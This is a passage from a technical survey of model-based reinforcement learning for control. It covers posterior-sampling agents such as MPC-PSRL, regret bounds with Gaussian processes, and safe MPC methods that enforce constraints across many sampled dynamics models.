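3. updates the posterior over the output weights;
4. draws one set of weights for the dynamics and one for the reward, and plans with them for the whole next episode.

The last hidden layer has about as many units as there are state variables and inputs combined. In a task with 20 state variables and 7 inputs, 27 features would give 540 output weights for the dynamics. All 20 predictions share the same features and noise level, so the computer inverts only one 27-by-27 matrix.

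The algorithm treats the tens of thousands of weights in the earlier layers as exactly known. If the network gives nearly the same features to a familiar arm position and to one the arm has never been in, the regression assigns nearly the same uncertainty to its predictions for both.

### Planning by the cross-entropy method

MPC-PSRL plans with the cross-entropy method. The planner draws many action sequences from a Gaussian distribution, simulates each one with the sampled model and keeps the few with the highest predicted reward. It then fits a new Gaussian to those and draws again.

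For a single action whose best value is 1, the planner might start with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If it draws −1.3, −0.6, −0.2, 0.1, 0.4, 0.7, 1.2 and 1.6 and keeps the best two, 0.7 and 1.2, the next round has a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.25. Its best two draws might be 0.97 and 1.04.

The method needs no derivatives and works with any reward function, but it takes a lot of computation. A plan for the arm that pushes objects has 25 steps with 7 joint torques each, or 175 numbers. At every step, the planner tries up to five rounds of 500 plans. Even 2,500 plans cover little of a 175-dimensional space, so the planner can settle on a mediocre plan if none of its early samples are near a better one. Fan and Ming warn that MPC might fail in tasks with more dimensions.

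*Model-Based Robot Learning Control with Uncertainty Directed Exploration* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) had already combined this planner with posterior sampling. Its algorithm, PSMPC, trains an ensemble of five neural networks and picks one at random for each episode. The ensemble is a crude posterior because it contains only five models. In five tests each on a simulated running robot and a seven-joint arm, PSMPC needed less experience than MPC with a single network, and much less than a model-free agent.

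Because PSMPC planned at every step, it took more computing time than the model-free agent. Cao and colleagues therefore also trained a policy network to imitate the planner, using the average of the actions planned with each ensemble member. Averaging can fail when the models produce different plans. If half the plans pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average action leads straight into it.

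### The 2021 benchmarks

Fan and Ming used four simulated tasks. Cartpole has four state variables and one input, and Pendulum has three state variables and one input. In Reacher, which has 17 state variables and seven inputs, a seven-joint arm moves its hand to a random goal. In Pusher, which has 20 state variables and seven inputs, a similar arm pushes an object to a goal. Episodes last 200 steps in Cartpole and Pendulum and 150 steps in Reacher and Pusher.

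They compared MPC-PSRL with two model-based and two model-free agents:

- PETS plans with the same cross-entropy method, but averages the predicted reward over an ensemble of networks. It has to know the reward function.
- MBPO uses the same kind of ensemble to generate short simulated runs, on which it trains a policy network.
- SAC is model-free and earns a bonus for keeping its actions varied.
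- DDPG is model-free and learns a policy together with an estimate of each action's long-run reward.

The table gives the average number of episodes until the model-based agents stopped improving. The learning curves average five trials.

| Agent | Reacher, known reward | Pusher, known reward | Reacher, learned reward | Pusher, learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPC-PSRL | 20.2 | 146.6 | 29.8 | 151.6 |
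| PETS | 26.2 | 193.4 | – | – |
| MBPO | 34.6 | 209.4 | 54.2 | 225.0 |

The model-free agents needed around 1,000 episodes on both tasks, and MPC-PSRL matched SAC's final performance. On Cartpole and Pendulum with known rewards, all the model-based agents did about equally well, but when Fan and Ming added noise to the dynamics and rewards, MPC-PSRL learned faster than the others. MPC-PSRL took about four hours to run 150,000 steps of Reacher or Pusher, compared with three for PETS and MBPO and one for the model-free agents.

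Fan and Ming credit the improvement over PETS to a better model of uncertainty and to posterior sampling. The two agents differ in both respects, and Fan and Ming did not test the Bayesian model with averaged predictions, which would have separated the two effects. Other evidence suggests that sampling mattered little on Reacher and Pusher. In *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020) tried three ways of exploring on these tasks with the same kind of model, and all three did equally well. Fan and Ming's baselines date from 2018 and 2019, so it remains largely unclear how MPC-PSRL would compare with newer agents.

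### How noise smooths the value function

In the proof for Bayesian MPC, the constant $L$, which converts errors in the predicted next state into future cost, can grow exponentially with the length of the episode. Fan and Ming's theoretical contribution is to use the noise to avoid this exponential growth.

In the regret decomposition for PSRL, each step contributes the difference between two expected future costs, one for the next state in the true system and one for the next state in the sampled model. Let $p$ and $\tilde p$ be the probability densities of these two next states, and $\tilde J$ the future cost. If an episode has $H$ steps and no step costs more than $r_{\max}$ in size, $\tilde J$ is at most $Hr_{\max}$ in size, and

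$$\Big|\int \tilde J(x')\big(p(x')-\tilde p(x')\big)\,dx'\Big|\le Hr_{\max}\int\big|p(x')-\tilde p(x')\big|\,dx' .$$

The integral on the right measures how far the two densities fail to overlap. With Gaussian noise, they are two identical bell curves with standard deviation $\sigma$, whose centres are a distance $\Delta$ apart. In one dimension the curves cross halfway between the centres, and by symmetry

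$$\int|p-\tilde p|\,dx'=2\Pr\big(|w|<\Delta/2\big)\le\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{\Delta}{\sigma},$$

because the density of the noise is never higher than $1/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$. In several dimensions, one can rotate the axes so that the centres differ along only one of them. The constant is therefore

$$L=\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{Hr_{\max}}{\sigma}\approx\frac{0.8\,Hr_{\max}}{\sigma},$$

which grows only in proportion to $H$.

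For the system $x_{t+1}=0.9\,x_t+u_t+w_t$, with 50-step episodes, a noise level of 0.1 and a per-step cost between 0 and 1, this gives an $L$ of about 400. The proof for Bayesian MPC gave 59,000, and the true sensitivity is at most 3.25. By the same rough calculation as before, the regret bound falls below the largest possible regret after about 130 episodes instead of 2.8 million.

The argument doesn't require $\tilde J$ to be continuous, so it also covers a robot whose plan jumps from one gap to another. It doesn't require an optimal policy either, so it would also work for the MPC controller in Bayesian MPC if the noise is Gaussian and the costs are bounded. Less noise makes $L$ larger but also makes each observation more informative, and the two effects cancel in the main term of the bound. Large penalties remain a problem because they increase $L$ even for states far from where they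 apply. If hitting a wall costs 100 and every other step costs at most 1, the penalty makes $L$ a hundred times larger.

To bound the regret, Fan and Ming also need the total prediction error. Let $s_e$ be the largest posterior standard deviation that the agent encounters in episode $e$, and let $n$ be the number of state variables. Ignoring constants and logarithms, each of the $H$ steps has a prediction error of at most $\sqrt n\,s_e$, and each unit of error costs about $H$. Over $T$ steps, or $T/H$ episodes, the regret is therefore at most about

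$$H^2\sqrt n\sum_e s_e\;\le\;H^2\sqrt n\,\sqrt{\frac TH}\,\sqrt{\sum_e s_e^2}\;\le\;H^{3/2}\,d\,\sqrt T ,$$

where $d$ is the number of state variables and inputs together. The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The second holds because the sum of $s_e^2$ is at most about $d$ in a linear model, where each visit to an uncertain input removes some of the uncertainty. If the model is linear in $d_\phi$ features instead, $d_\phi$ takes the place of $d$.

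### Where the algorithm departs from the theorem

The proof assumes fixed features, but MPC-PSRL changes them after every episode. The same prior on the weights then describes a different set of models, while the regret decomposition requires the true system and the sampled model to have the same distribution. The algorithm also uses the same data to choose the features and to fit the weights, which can make the posterior too narrow. Fan and Ming argue that recomputing the old features preserves the theory in practice, but they do not prove it.

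The planner isn't optimal for the sampled model either. It looks 20 to 30 steps ahead in episodes of 150 or 200, with no estimate of the reward beyond that. Regret measured against the same planner using the true model, as in Bayesian MPC, would leave out the loss from this short horizon.

The proof also has a gap. Flynn and colleagues point out that it treats the model error at each visited state as Gaussian given the earlier data, although the true dynamics help determine which states the agent visits. Suppose the dynamics carry the system to whichever of 100 places has the largest error. If the errors are independent, the error there averages 2.5 standard deviations, whereas it would average zero at a place chosen in advance.

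MPC-PSRL also has no safety mechanism. Its planner maximises reward without state constraints or a terminal safe set, and the agent acts randomly throughout the first episode. Random actions are harmless in a simulator, but on a real robot arm they could cause damage before the agent has learned anything.

### Optimistic methods and how they explored

Two papers from 2020 proved worst-case regret bounds for optimistic agents in similar systems.

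*Information Theoretic Regret Bounds for Online Nonlinear Control* (Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020) analyses LC³, an algorithm that assumes the dynamics are linear in known features. LC³ builds a confidence set for the weights, then picks the policy and the weights in that set that together give the lowest predicted cost. This search is NP-hard in general, so the theorem assumes that a separate procedure can solve it.

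In their experiments, Kakade and colleagues used posterior sampling instead. They drew weights from the posterior, whose spread they adjusted, and planned with model predictive path integral control. This planner also samples action sequences but averages them, counting the better ones more heavily. The results published under the name LC³ are therefore evidence for posterior sampling with MPC.

One experiment tested agents in a maze for 50 episodes of 30 steps each. With the best setting, the agent reached the goal in all four runs, and first did so after an average of 25 episodes. PETS and a randomly moving agent never reached it. On simple benchmark tasks, the method did well even without sampling, which again suggests that those tasks need little exploration.

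Unlike MPC-PSRL, this agent keeps its features fixed, as the theory requires. This limited it on Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, where it ranked seventh of eleven methods because random wave-shaped features could not represent the contacts with the ground. In another task, an arm and hand had to pick up a ball with unknown physical properties. The agent failed completely with random features, but succeeded within ten attempts when its features were the predictions of six physics simulators, each set to different physical properties for the ball.

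Curi and colleagues made optimism practical with an algorithm called H-UCRL. It gives the planner an extra, imaginary input $\eta$ for each state variable and predicts

$$x_{k+1}=\mu(x_k,u_k)+\beta\,s(x_k,u_k)\,\eta_k,\qquad -1\le\eta_k\le 1 .$$

The planner can then pick the most favourable next state within the model's error band, and any ordinary planner can search over $u$ and $\eta$ together. Only $u$ goes to the real system. SafeMPC similarly simplifies the problem by letting the model error differ at every step, but it assumes the worst error rather than the best, as H-UCRL does.

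The experiments did use this optimism. In one, the agent had to swing a pendulum upright, with a reward only near the top and a penalty for every use of the motor. All methods succeeded without the penalty, but only H-UCRL succeeded when the penalty was highest. A planner that averaged over the models left the pendulum hanging because the expected reward did not outweigh the penalty. Posterior sampling also failed.

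Curi and colleagues attribute that failure to the approximate posterior. Suppose a manoeuvre passes through three regions, and only one of five networks predicts success in each region, a different network each time. No single network predicts that the whole manoeuvre will work, so an agent that samples one network per episode never tries it. H-UCRL can use a different optimistic prediction in each region. Curi and colleagues report that GP models with random features have the same weakness, so replacing the ensemble with a Bayesian last layer might not fix the problem.

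H-UCRL's regret bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with episode length, because the simulated path can drift from the real one. If the factor is 2 per step, it exceeds a million after 20 steps. Some later comparisons use a simplified version of the algorithm. The version in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Through Optimistic Thompson Sampling* (Bayrooti, Ek and Prorok, 2024) draws several plausible next states at each simulated step and continues from the one with the highest immediate reward, so it can miss a state that leads to high reward only later.

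### Regret bounds for Gaussian processes

With a GP, the regret depends on the information gain, which measures how much can be learned about the dynamics from the observations. The largest possible information gain from $T$ steps is $\Gamma$, and the average gain from the data the agent collects is $\gamma$. The average is never larger than $\Gamma$ and can be much smaller, because a good agent eventually stops visiting informative states.

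Flynn and colleagues compare their bounds with earlier ones, including those in Chowdhury and Gopalan's *Online Learning in Kernelized Markov Decision Processes* (2019). The table leaves out logarithms and small differences in how the papers define the information gain.

| Algorithm | Exploration | Regret bound | Holds for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GP posterior sampling (2019) | sampling | $L\,e^{\Gamma}\sqrt{\Gamma T}$ | average over the prior |
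| LC³ (2020) | optimism | $H\,\Gamma\sqrt T$ | every system in a class |
| H-UCRL (2020) | optimism | $H^{3/2}\,\Gamma^{(H+1)/2}\sqrt T$ | every system in a class |
| MPC-PSRL's theory (2021) | sampling | $H^{3/2}\,\Gamma\sqrt T$ | average over the prior |
| GP-PSRL (2026) | sampling | $H\sqrt{\gamma T}$ | average over the prior |

Having $\Gamma$ under the square root matters most for rough functions. In Matérn kernels, the parameter $\nu$ sets how smooth the functions are. With $\nu=3/2$ and a total of four state variables and inputs, $\Gamma$ grows like $T^{4/7}$. A bound of order $\Gamma\sqrt T$ then grows faster than $T$ and guarantees nothing, but a bound of order $\sqrt{\Gamma T}$ grows like $T^{11/14}$, so the average regret per step shrinks to zero.

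*No-Regret Thompson Sampling for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Bayrooti, Prorok and colleagues, October 2025) proves a bound of order $\sqrt{\Gamma T}$ for an agent that models rewards and dynamics jointly. The bound holds with high probability over systems drawn from the prior. The dynamics are deterministic, so there is no noise to smooth the future cost, and the proof has to assume that the value functions are twice differentiable with bounded slope and curvature. The value functions of optimal plans often violate this assumption. In the earlier example, the optimal cost has a corner at $x=0$, where the best action jumps from −1 to 1. The bound has no separate factor of the episode length $H$, but the limits on slope and curvature may themselves grow with $H$.

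Bayrooti and colleagues also tested what happens when the prior is too smooth, running 200 trials of 1,000 episodes each. When they drew the environments from the agent's prior, smoother kernels gave lower regret. But in navigation tasks with a reward only near the goal, the smoothest kernel did worse than the rougher ones because its assumptions were wrong.

### Keeping the states in a ball

Flynn and colleagues' 2026 proof allows for noise and an unbounded state space. The 2019 analysis assumed a bounded state space, which is inconsistent with Gaussian noise. Boundedness matters because, for common kernels, observations far apart provide almost no information about each other. If the agent can keep moving to new, distant states, every step is informative, so $\Gamma$ and $\sqrt{\Gamma T}$ both grow in proportion to $T$.

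The first part of the proof shows that the states stay close together. The largest value of a GP with bounded prior variance grows very slowly with the size of the region it is taken over. Similarly, the largest of 1,000 independent standard Gaussian draws averages about 3.2, and the largest of a million about 4.9. A ball of radius $R$ in $d$ dimensions contains roughly $R^d$ nearly independent patches, so the largest value of the dynamics on it grows only like $\sqrt{d\ln R}$. Apart from the noise, the next state from anywhere in a large ball therefore lands much closer to the centre than to the edge.

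Flynn and colleagues apply this argument step by step through the episode. With probability at least $1-2/T$, all visited states lie in a ball whose radius grows like $\sqrt{d\ln T}$. Increasing $T$ from 2,000 steps to two million increases the radius by less than 40%. Curi and colleagues had also bounded the visited states, but the radius in their bound grows exponentially with the episode length.

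The second part bounds the regret inside the ball. The noise argument again bounds differences in future cost by about $H$ times the prediction error. To close the gap in Fan and Ming's proof, Flynn and colleagues need a bound on the error that holds at all inputs in the ball at once. They place a fine grid over the ball and bound the errors at the grid points together. They then use chaining, a technique based on a series of ever finer grids, to show that the errors between the points are negligible.

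At every visited input, the error is then at most a logarithmic factor times the posterior standard deviation $s_t$. The sum of $s_t^2$ over all steps is at most about $\gamma$, so by Cauchy–Schwarz the sum of $s_t$ is at most about $\sqrt{\gamma T}$. Multiplying by $H$ gives the bound. Proofs based on confidence sets replace the logarithmic factor with a multiplier like SafeMPC's $\beta_n$, which grows like the square root of the information gain and leads to $\Gamma\sqrt T$.

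The ball argument requires a prior under which the dynamics do not grow with the state. The dynamics of a linear model such as $x_{t+1}=1.2\,x_t+u_t+w_t$ do grow with the state, so the theorem doesn't cover the linear case that Fan and Ming analysed. Flynn and colleagues expect that extending it to such systems would require restricting the agent to policies that stabilise them. A network's last layer could meet the conditions if its features were bounded, smooth and fixed. It is unknown whether $\sqrt{\gamma T}$ is the best possible rate.

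The experiments tested the theory on a navigation task in the plane, with two state variables, two inputs and 100 episodes of 20 steps. They used 20 seeds and four priors: the very smooth squared exponential kernel and Matérn kernels with $\nu$ of 5/2, 3/2 and 1/2. In each run, the true dynamics were drawn from the agent's prior. Regret grew more slowly than $T$ under all four priors and was lower for smoother ones. The growth rates were close to those predicted, and regret rose about linearly with episode length, from 20 to 160 steps.

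The experiment supports the rates but not the size of the bound. The bound is divided by the standard deviation of the noise, which was only 0.001, so it would be thousands of times larger than the largest possible regret. Instead of using MPC, the agent divided the state space into a grid and computed a nearly optimal policy for each sampled model by value iteration, which works backwards from the end of the episode and is practical only with few state variables. The obstacle in the middle of the task was only a penalty in the reward, so the agent could run into it while learning.

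## Enforcing constraints on many sampled models at once

A posterior-sampling agent explores because it acts as if one sampled model were true. If it instead draws many models and accepts only plans that are safe in all of them, it acts cautiously.

The PSRL agent in the system $x_{t+1}=x_t+\theta u_t+w_t$ starts at 0 and tries to land on 1 while staying below 1.5. If the true $\theta$ is 1.5, acting on a single low sample could send the state to nearly 3. Suppose the agent instead draws five values, 0.5, 0.8, 1.0, 1.4 and 1.9, and needs one action that keeps the state below 1.5 for each of them. Ignoring noise, the largest sample limits $u$ to about 0.79, so the true state lands no higher than about 1.2. In this example, the constraint holds even though no sample equals the true $\theta$, because one sample is larger and therefore limits the action more tightly than the true value would.

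### One plan for many models

In 2024, Prajapat and colleagues built this idea into an MPC solver. Ideally, their controller would find one input sequence that satisfies the constraints for every function in the GP's confidence set. That set contains infinitely many functions, so the controller draws $M$ functions $g^1,\dots,g^M$ from the GP and solves

$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\quad & \frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\ell(x_k^m,u_k)\\
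\text{subject to}\quad & x_0^m=x,\\
& x_{k+1}^m=h(x_k^m,u_k)+g^m(x_k^m,u_k),\\
& x_k^m\in\mathcal X,\quad u_k\in\mathcal U,\quad x_N^m\in\mathcal S_N\quad\text{for every } m .
\end{aligned}
$$

As in SafeMPC, $h$ is the known part of the dynamics. All models receive the same inputs, because the correct model is unknown. The cost is an average over the models, but the constraints apply to each one.

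Each $g^m$ has to be the same function at every step of the plan. This avoids both taking a separate worst case at each step, as SafeMPC does, and treating errors at different steps as independent, as the linearised predictions in cautious MPC do.

Suppose a patch of track has an unknown slope that changes a cart's speed by $s$ metres per second in one direction and by $-s$ in the other, where $s$ has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the cart goes out and back over the patch, the two changes cancel in every sampled model, but adding a separate two-standard-deviation worst case for each crossing gives a total of 0.4 metres per second. If the cart crosses ten times in the same direction, the total change has a standard deviation of 1 across the sampled models, but treating the crossings as independent gives only 0.32.

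### Drawing a function piece by piece

No computer can store a random function with infinitely many inputs, so the controller draws only the values that the planner needs. Suppose the GP's prediction has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1 at each of two nearby inputs, and the two values have a correlation of 0.9. If the controller draws 0.07 at the first input, it adds this value to that sample's own data, as if it had measured it exactly. The sample's prediction at the second input then has mean 0.063 and standard deviation 0.044. If the planner returns to the first input, it gets 0.07 again. Each of the $M$ samples has its own list of imaginary measurements, and the real data stay the same.

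The controller combines this with sequential quadratic programming. The solver starts from a guess of all planned states and inputs and improves it by solving a series of simpler quadratic problems. Setting up these problems requires the functions' slopes as well as their values, so the controller draws both together. Because the guess covers every state in the plan, a graphics processor can draw the values for the whole horizon in parallel instead of simulating one step after another. Once the solver has converged, the planned trajectories are exact simulations of the sampled functions.

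Prajapat and colleagues compared this with the older methods on a simulated pendulum whose dynamics were known only from 45 data points. As a reference, they simulated 200,000 sampled functions under one fixed input sequence of 31 steps, which lasted just under half a second. The ellipsoids from cautious MPC covered far too little of the region these simulations reached, while those from SafeMPC grew exponentially and covered far too much. The region spanned by only 20 sampled trajectories was close to the reference. Because the reference came from the same GP, the comparison tests how well each method propagates the GP's uncertainty, but not whether the GP modelled the pendulum accurately.

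In a second simulation, a car planning 16 steps ahead with 20 sampled models overtook other vehicles and reached its destination without violating the constraints. The table gives the average time per plan in milliseconds. The sampling ran on a high-end graphics card.

| Sampled models | One solver iteration | Two solver iterations |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21 | 43 |
| 10 | 24 | 50 |
| 20 | 32 | 64 |
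| 40 | 51 | 100 |
| 80 | 111 | 235 |

The car needed a new input every 60 milliseconds. The demonstration used 20 models and two iterations, which takes slightly longer than that. With a single iteration, up to 40 models fit within the limit.

The guarantee from Prajapat and colleagues covers the ideal problem with infinitely many functions. For the sampled version, they proved only that some sample comes arbitrarily close to the true function as $M$ goes to infinity. They left out the terminal safe set in both simulations.

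### How many samples are enough

A finite number of sampled trajectories covers only part of what could happen, so the real system may do slightly worse than all of them. In *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) calculate how many functions to sample so that at least one is likely to lie within a distance $\zeta$ of the true function at every input. The planner then needs only a margin large enough to cover $\zeta$ and the noise.

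The bound is simplest for samples drawn from the prior, before any data. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state it as

$$M\ \ge\ \frac{\log\delta}{\log\!\Big(1-\exp\!\big(-d\,(B^2/2+\varphi(\zeta))\big)\Big)} .$$

Here

- $M$ is the number of sampled models;
- $\delta$ is the acceptable probability that none of them is close enough;
- $d$ is the number of state variables, each with its own independent GP;
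- $B$ bounds the norm of the difference between the true dynamics and the prior mean, as in SafeMPC;
- $\varphi(\zeta)$ is the small-ball exponent. A function drawn from a GP with mean zero stays between $-\zeta$ and $\zeta$ at all inputs with probability $e^{-\varphi(\zeta)}$.

The derivation of the formula starts with one state variable. A sample stays within $\zeta$ of the prior mean with probability $e^{-\varphi}$. Requiring it to stay within $\zeta$ of the true function instead multiplies this probability by at least $e^{-B^2/2}$. Similarly, a standard Gaussian draw lands within 0.1 of 0 with probability 0.080 and within 0.1 of 1 with probability 0.048, which is smaller by a factor of about $e^{-1/2}$. One sample is therefore close enough to the true function with probability at least $e^{-(B^2/2+\varphi)}$. With $d$ state variables, all $d$ independent components have to be close, so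 this bound is raised to the $d$th power. If $p$ is the result, $M$ samples all miss with probability at most $(1-p)^M$, and setting this to $\delta$ gives the formula.

With $\delta=0.01$, $B=1$ and $\varphi=3$, the numbers are as follows.

| State variables | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 151 |
| 2 | about 5,050 |
| 3 | about 167,000 |
| 4 | about 5.5 million |

With one state variable, raising the confidence by lowering $\delta$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 only doubles the number of samples required, from 151 to 301. Doubling $B$ instead raises it from 151 to 682. Reducing the tolerance $\zeta$ increases the number most, because $\varphi$ is in the exponent and grows as $\zeta$ shrinks. For a Matérn kernel of smoothness $\nu$ and a GP with $q$ inputs, the known upper bound on $\varphi$ grows like $(1/\zeta)^{q/\nu}$. With $q=3$ and $\nu=3/2$, halving $\zeta$ multiplies this bound by four. If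 $\varphi$ follows the bound and rises from 3 to 12, the number of samples required rises from 151 to about 1.2 million. For the smoother squared exponential kernel, $\varphi$ grows only like a power of $\log(1/\zeta)$.

The true function only has to have a norm below $B$, and doesn't have to be a draw from the GP. Draws from the GP generally have infinite norm, but this isn't a problem here because a function with infinite norm can still lie within $\zeta$ of one with finite norm.

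Data can considerably reduce the number of samples needed by concentrating the posterior around the truth. For a simulated pendulum with 36 data points, Prajapat and colleagues estimated the probability of a close sample by counting how many posterior samples stayed near the posterior mean. They found that 70 samples were enough for a tolerance of 0.002 and a $\delta$ of 0.001. By the formula, about one sample in eleven was close enough.

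### Discarding the models that were wrong

The controller doesn't know which sample is the close one, so it draws a ball around every sampled trajectory. If nearby states can move apart by a factor of at most $L$ per step, the radius after $k$ steps is

$$(\zeta+\bar w)\,(1+L+\dots+L^{k-1}),$$

where $\bar w$ bounds the noise. This is the same worst-case growth that makes simple error sets too large, but it starts from a much smaller error. In the earlier example with $L=1.2$, an error of 0.05 per step grew to 1.30 after ten steps. An error of 0.001 grows to only 0.026. Feedback in the predictions can reduce $L$, and so can a contraction metric like the one Dubied and colleagues use.

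In a simulated evasive manoeuvre, a car changed lanes within 51 steps of 60 milliseconds each. With feedback, $L$ was 1.0016, so the radius grew to only about 53 times the error of one step. Prajapat and colleagues computed the region of possible paths with 200, 20,000 and 20 million samples. The region became tighter with more samples, but $\zeta$ barely improved beyond a certain number. SafeMPC's ellipsoids became extremely large within 14 steps. The noise bound was only one millionth, which favours the sampling method because it still assumes worst-case noise.

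Recursive feasibility can fail when the controller restarts every sampled model from the measured state. Suppose the state must stay below 1, and under the current plan one sampled model predicts the states 0, 0.3 and 0.9, while another predicts 0, 0.5 and 0.9. The controller applies the first input, measures 0.5, and has to restart both models from there. If the first model still adds 0.6 in the next step, it now predicts 1.1, so the rest of the old plan is no longer feasible. But the measurement has already shown that this model is wrong, because it had predicted 0.3.

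The controller therefore compares each model's new predictions with its old ones at every step and discards any model whose predictions changed by more than a tolerance. Prajapat and colleagues choose this tolerance so that a model within $\zeta$ of the truth always passes. They also tighten the constraints enough that the shifted plan stays feasible for every remaining model. If the controller has a feasible plan at the start, with probability at least $1-\delta$ it has one at every later step and never violates the constraints. This guarantee requires a terminal safe set that works for all the sampled models.

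With 70 sampled models, the simulated pendulum reached the upright position without violating its limits. One solver iteration took about 105 milliseconds, but inputs were only 15 milliseconds apart, so the simulation demonstrates the guarantee but not real-time control.

### Why so few samples seem to work

The car above planned with 20 samples, and Vignola and colleagues use 30 in their GP experiments. With two state variables, $B=1$ and $\varphi=3$, the bound guarantees only a 2.7% probability that at least one of 30 sampled models is close.

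One reason for the difference is that the bound requires a single sample to be close to the truth in every component and at every input, including inputs the system never visits. Keeping a plan safe often requires only that some sample be more dangerous than the truth along the planned path, as in the example with $\theta$. If the true $\theta$ comes from the same distribution as the samples, at least one of 30 samples exceeds it with probability 30/31, or about 97%.

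This depends on the system having few ways to fail. Suppose ten independent unknowns affect the risk, the true system has the median value of each, and the plan is safe only if at least one sample is worse than the true system in all ten. Each sample has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being that bad, so 30 samples include one only about 3% of the time. An engineer who uses 30 samples because that number worked in a simulation relies on the real system having few ways to fail.

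### Scenario optimisation

Scenario optimisation also enforces constraints on a finite number of samples, but it guarantees something different. *Convex Computations for Controlled Safety Invariant Sets of Black-box Discrete-time Dynamical Systems* (2025) summarises the classical theory, which goes back to Calafiore and Campi (2006). The designer draws $K$ independent samples of whatever is uncertain and solves a convex problem with one constraint for each. With confidence $1-\beta$, the solution then violates the constraint for at most a fraction $\alpha$ of new draws, provided that

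$$K\ \ge\ \frac{2}{\alpha}\Big(\ln\frac1\beta+m\Big),$$

where $m$ is the number of decision variables. A plan with two inputs over 16 steps has 32 variables, so a violation probability of 5% at 99% confidence takes 1,465 samples. More variables require more samples because they give the optimiser more freedom to fit its plan to the particular samples it was given.

MPC designers have mostly used this to handle noise, where each scenario is a sampled sequence of disturbances over the horizon, as *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) describes. The scenarios can also be sampled models. *Learning Dynamics from Infrequent Output Measurements for Uncertainty-Aware Optimal Control* (2025) applies one input trajectory to all posterior samples, averages the cost over them and enforces every constraint on every sample, much like the GP controller above.

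When the dynamics are nonlinear, the planning problem is usually not convex, and the theory then typically gives a guarantee only after the optimiser has found a solution. Lefringhausen, Srithasan and colleagues (2023), in *Learning-Based Optimal Control with Performance Guarantees for Unknown Systems with Latent States*, avoid this difficulty when the controller is already fixed. They simulate the controller on $K$ fresh posterior samples. If it satisfies the constraints in all of them, then with confidence $1-\beta$ its violation probability is at most $1-\beta^{1/K}$, even for a nonlinear system.

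With $K=151$ and $\beta=0.01$, this is 3%. The GP bound also gave 151 samples, each with a 3% chance of being close to the truth. The arithmetic is the same because both calculations find the number of draws needed to hit a set of models with probability 3%. Prajapat and colleagues need a draw that is close to the true model, which gives the planner nearly all the information it needs. Lefringhausen and colleagues check that the controller fails in none of the 151 sampled models, which shows that models in which it fails are rare.

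A low failure rate under the posterior is evidence about the real system only if that system is drawn from the designer's prior, as Lefringhausen and colleagues assume. If the prior is badly wrong, the controller may pass every simulated test and still fail on the real system. The GP bound treats the true dynamics as fixed, so it doesn't require this assumption, but it does require a correct value of $B$ and usually many more samples to plan for a system with several state variables.

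### Training a policy against the samples

Solving a planning problem for dozens of models at every step is slow. Vignola and colleagues apply the same constraint in reinforcement learning. Their algorithm, SBSRL, chooses a policy before each episode, so a trained network can act without planning. As in a CMDP, a policy is safe if its expected total cost over an episode stays within a budget $b$.

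Let $J_r(\pi,f)$ and $J_c(\pi,f)$ be the expected total reward and cost of policy $\pi$ in an episode with dynamics $f$. Before episode $e$, the agent solves

$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_\pi\quad & J_r(\pi,\mu_e)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & J_c(\pi,f_e^m)\le b-\Delta_\zeta\quad\text{for } m=1,\dots,M,\\
& J_s(\pi,\mu_e)\ge\kappa_e .
\end{aligned}
$$

It maximises reward in the GP's mean model $\mu_e$, keeps the cost below a tightened budget in all $M$ sampled models, and requires a minimum amount of exploration, measured by $J_s$, the expected sum of the GP's standard deviations along the trajectory.

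The agent draws the $M$ functions once, from the prior, and then clips them as the confidence set shrinks. For example, if a sample has the value 0.9 at some input and the confidence band there is now 0.2 to 0.6, the agent lowers the value to 0.6. If the true value is 0.5, the sample's error falls from 0.4 to 0.1. Clipping never moves a sample farther from a true value inside the band, so a sample that starts within $\zeta$ of the truth stays within $\zeta$ of it.

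The margin $\Delta_\zeta$ covers the difference in cost between the close sample and the real system. With $T$ steps per episode, costs of at most $c_{\max}$ per step and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the smoothing argument from the theory behind MPC-PSRL gives

$$\Delta_\zeta=\frac{\zeta\sqrt d\;T^2c_{\max}}{\sigma} .$$

The policy's cost is at most $b-\Delta_\zeta$ in the sample close to the real system, and at most $\Delta_\zeta$ higher in the real system. Its real cost is therefore at most $b$, so the policy is safe. By the theorem, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, this holds for every episode and for the final policy.

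The agent also needs a safe policy to start from. Vignola and colleagues assume that some policy has a cost of at most $b-\Delta$ in every model that the prior band allows, for some $\Delta$ larger than $\Delta_\zeta$. This policy remains available throughout, because clipping never moves a sample outside the prior band. The assumption is strong, since it requires an engineer to have a policy that is safe even under the worst model considered possible before learning. The policy and the prior might come from a simulator or recorded data.

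The assumption also limits $\zeta$. With two state variables, episodes of 100 steps, costs of at most 1 per step, noise of 0.1 and a starting policy that stays 10 below the budget, $\Delta_\zeta$ is below 10 only if $\zeta$ is below 0.00007. With a prior standard deviation of 1, $B=1$ and $\delta=0.01$, the formula for $M$ then gives almost four billion samples, even if a sample had to match the truth at just one input. The theorem shows that sampling can guarantee safety in principle, but an engineer can't use it to choose the number of samples for a system of this kind.

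### Exploration as a constraint

Many agents explore by adding an uncertainty bonus to the reward, with a weight chosen by the designer. Suppose one safe policy has a reward of 10 and an uncertainty of 0.5, and another has a reward of 8 and an uncertainty of 2. With a bonus weight of 2, the agent scores them at 11 and 12 and picks the second. If an uncertainty of 0.4 per episode is enough to keep learning, this choice gives up two points of reward unnecessarily. SBSRL picks the first policy with $\kappa_e=0.4$ and the second with $\kappa_e=1$.

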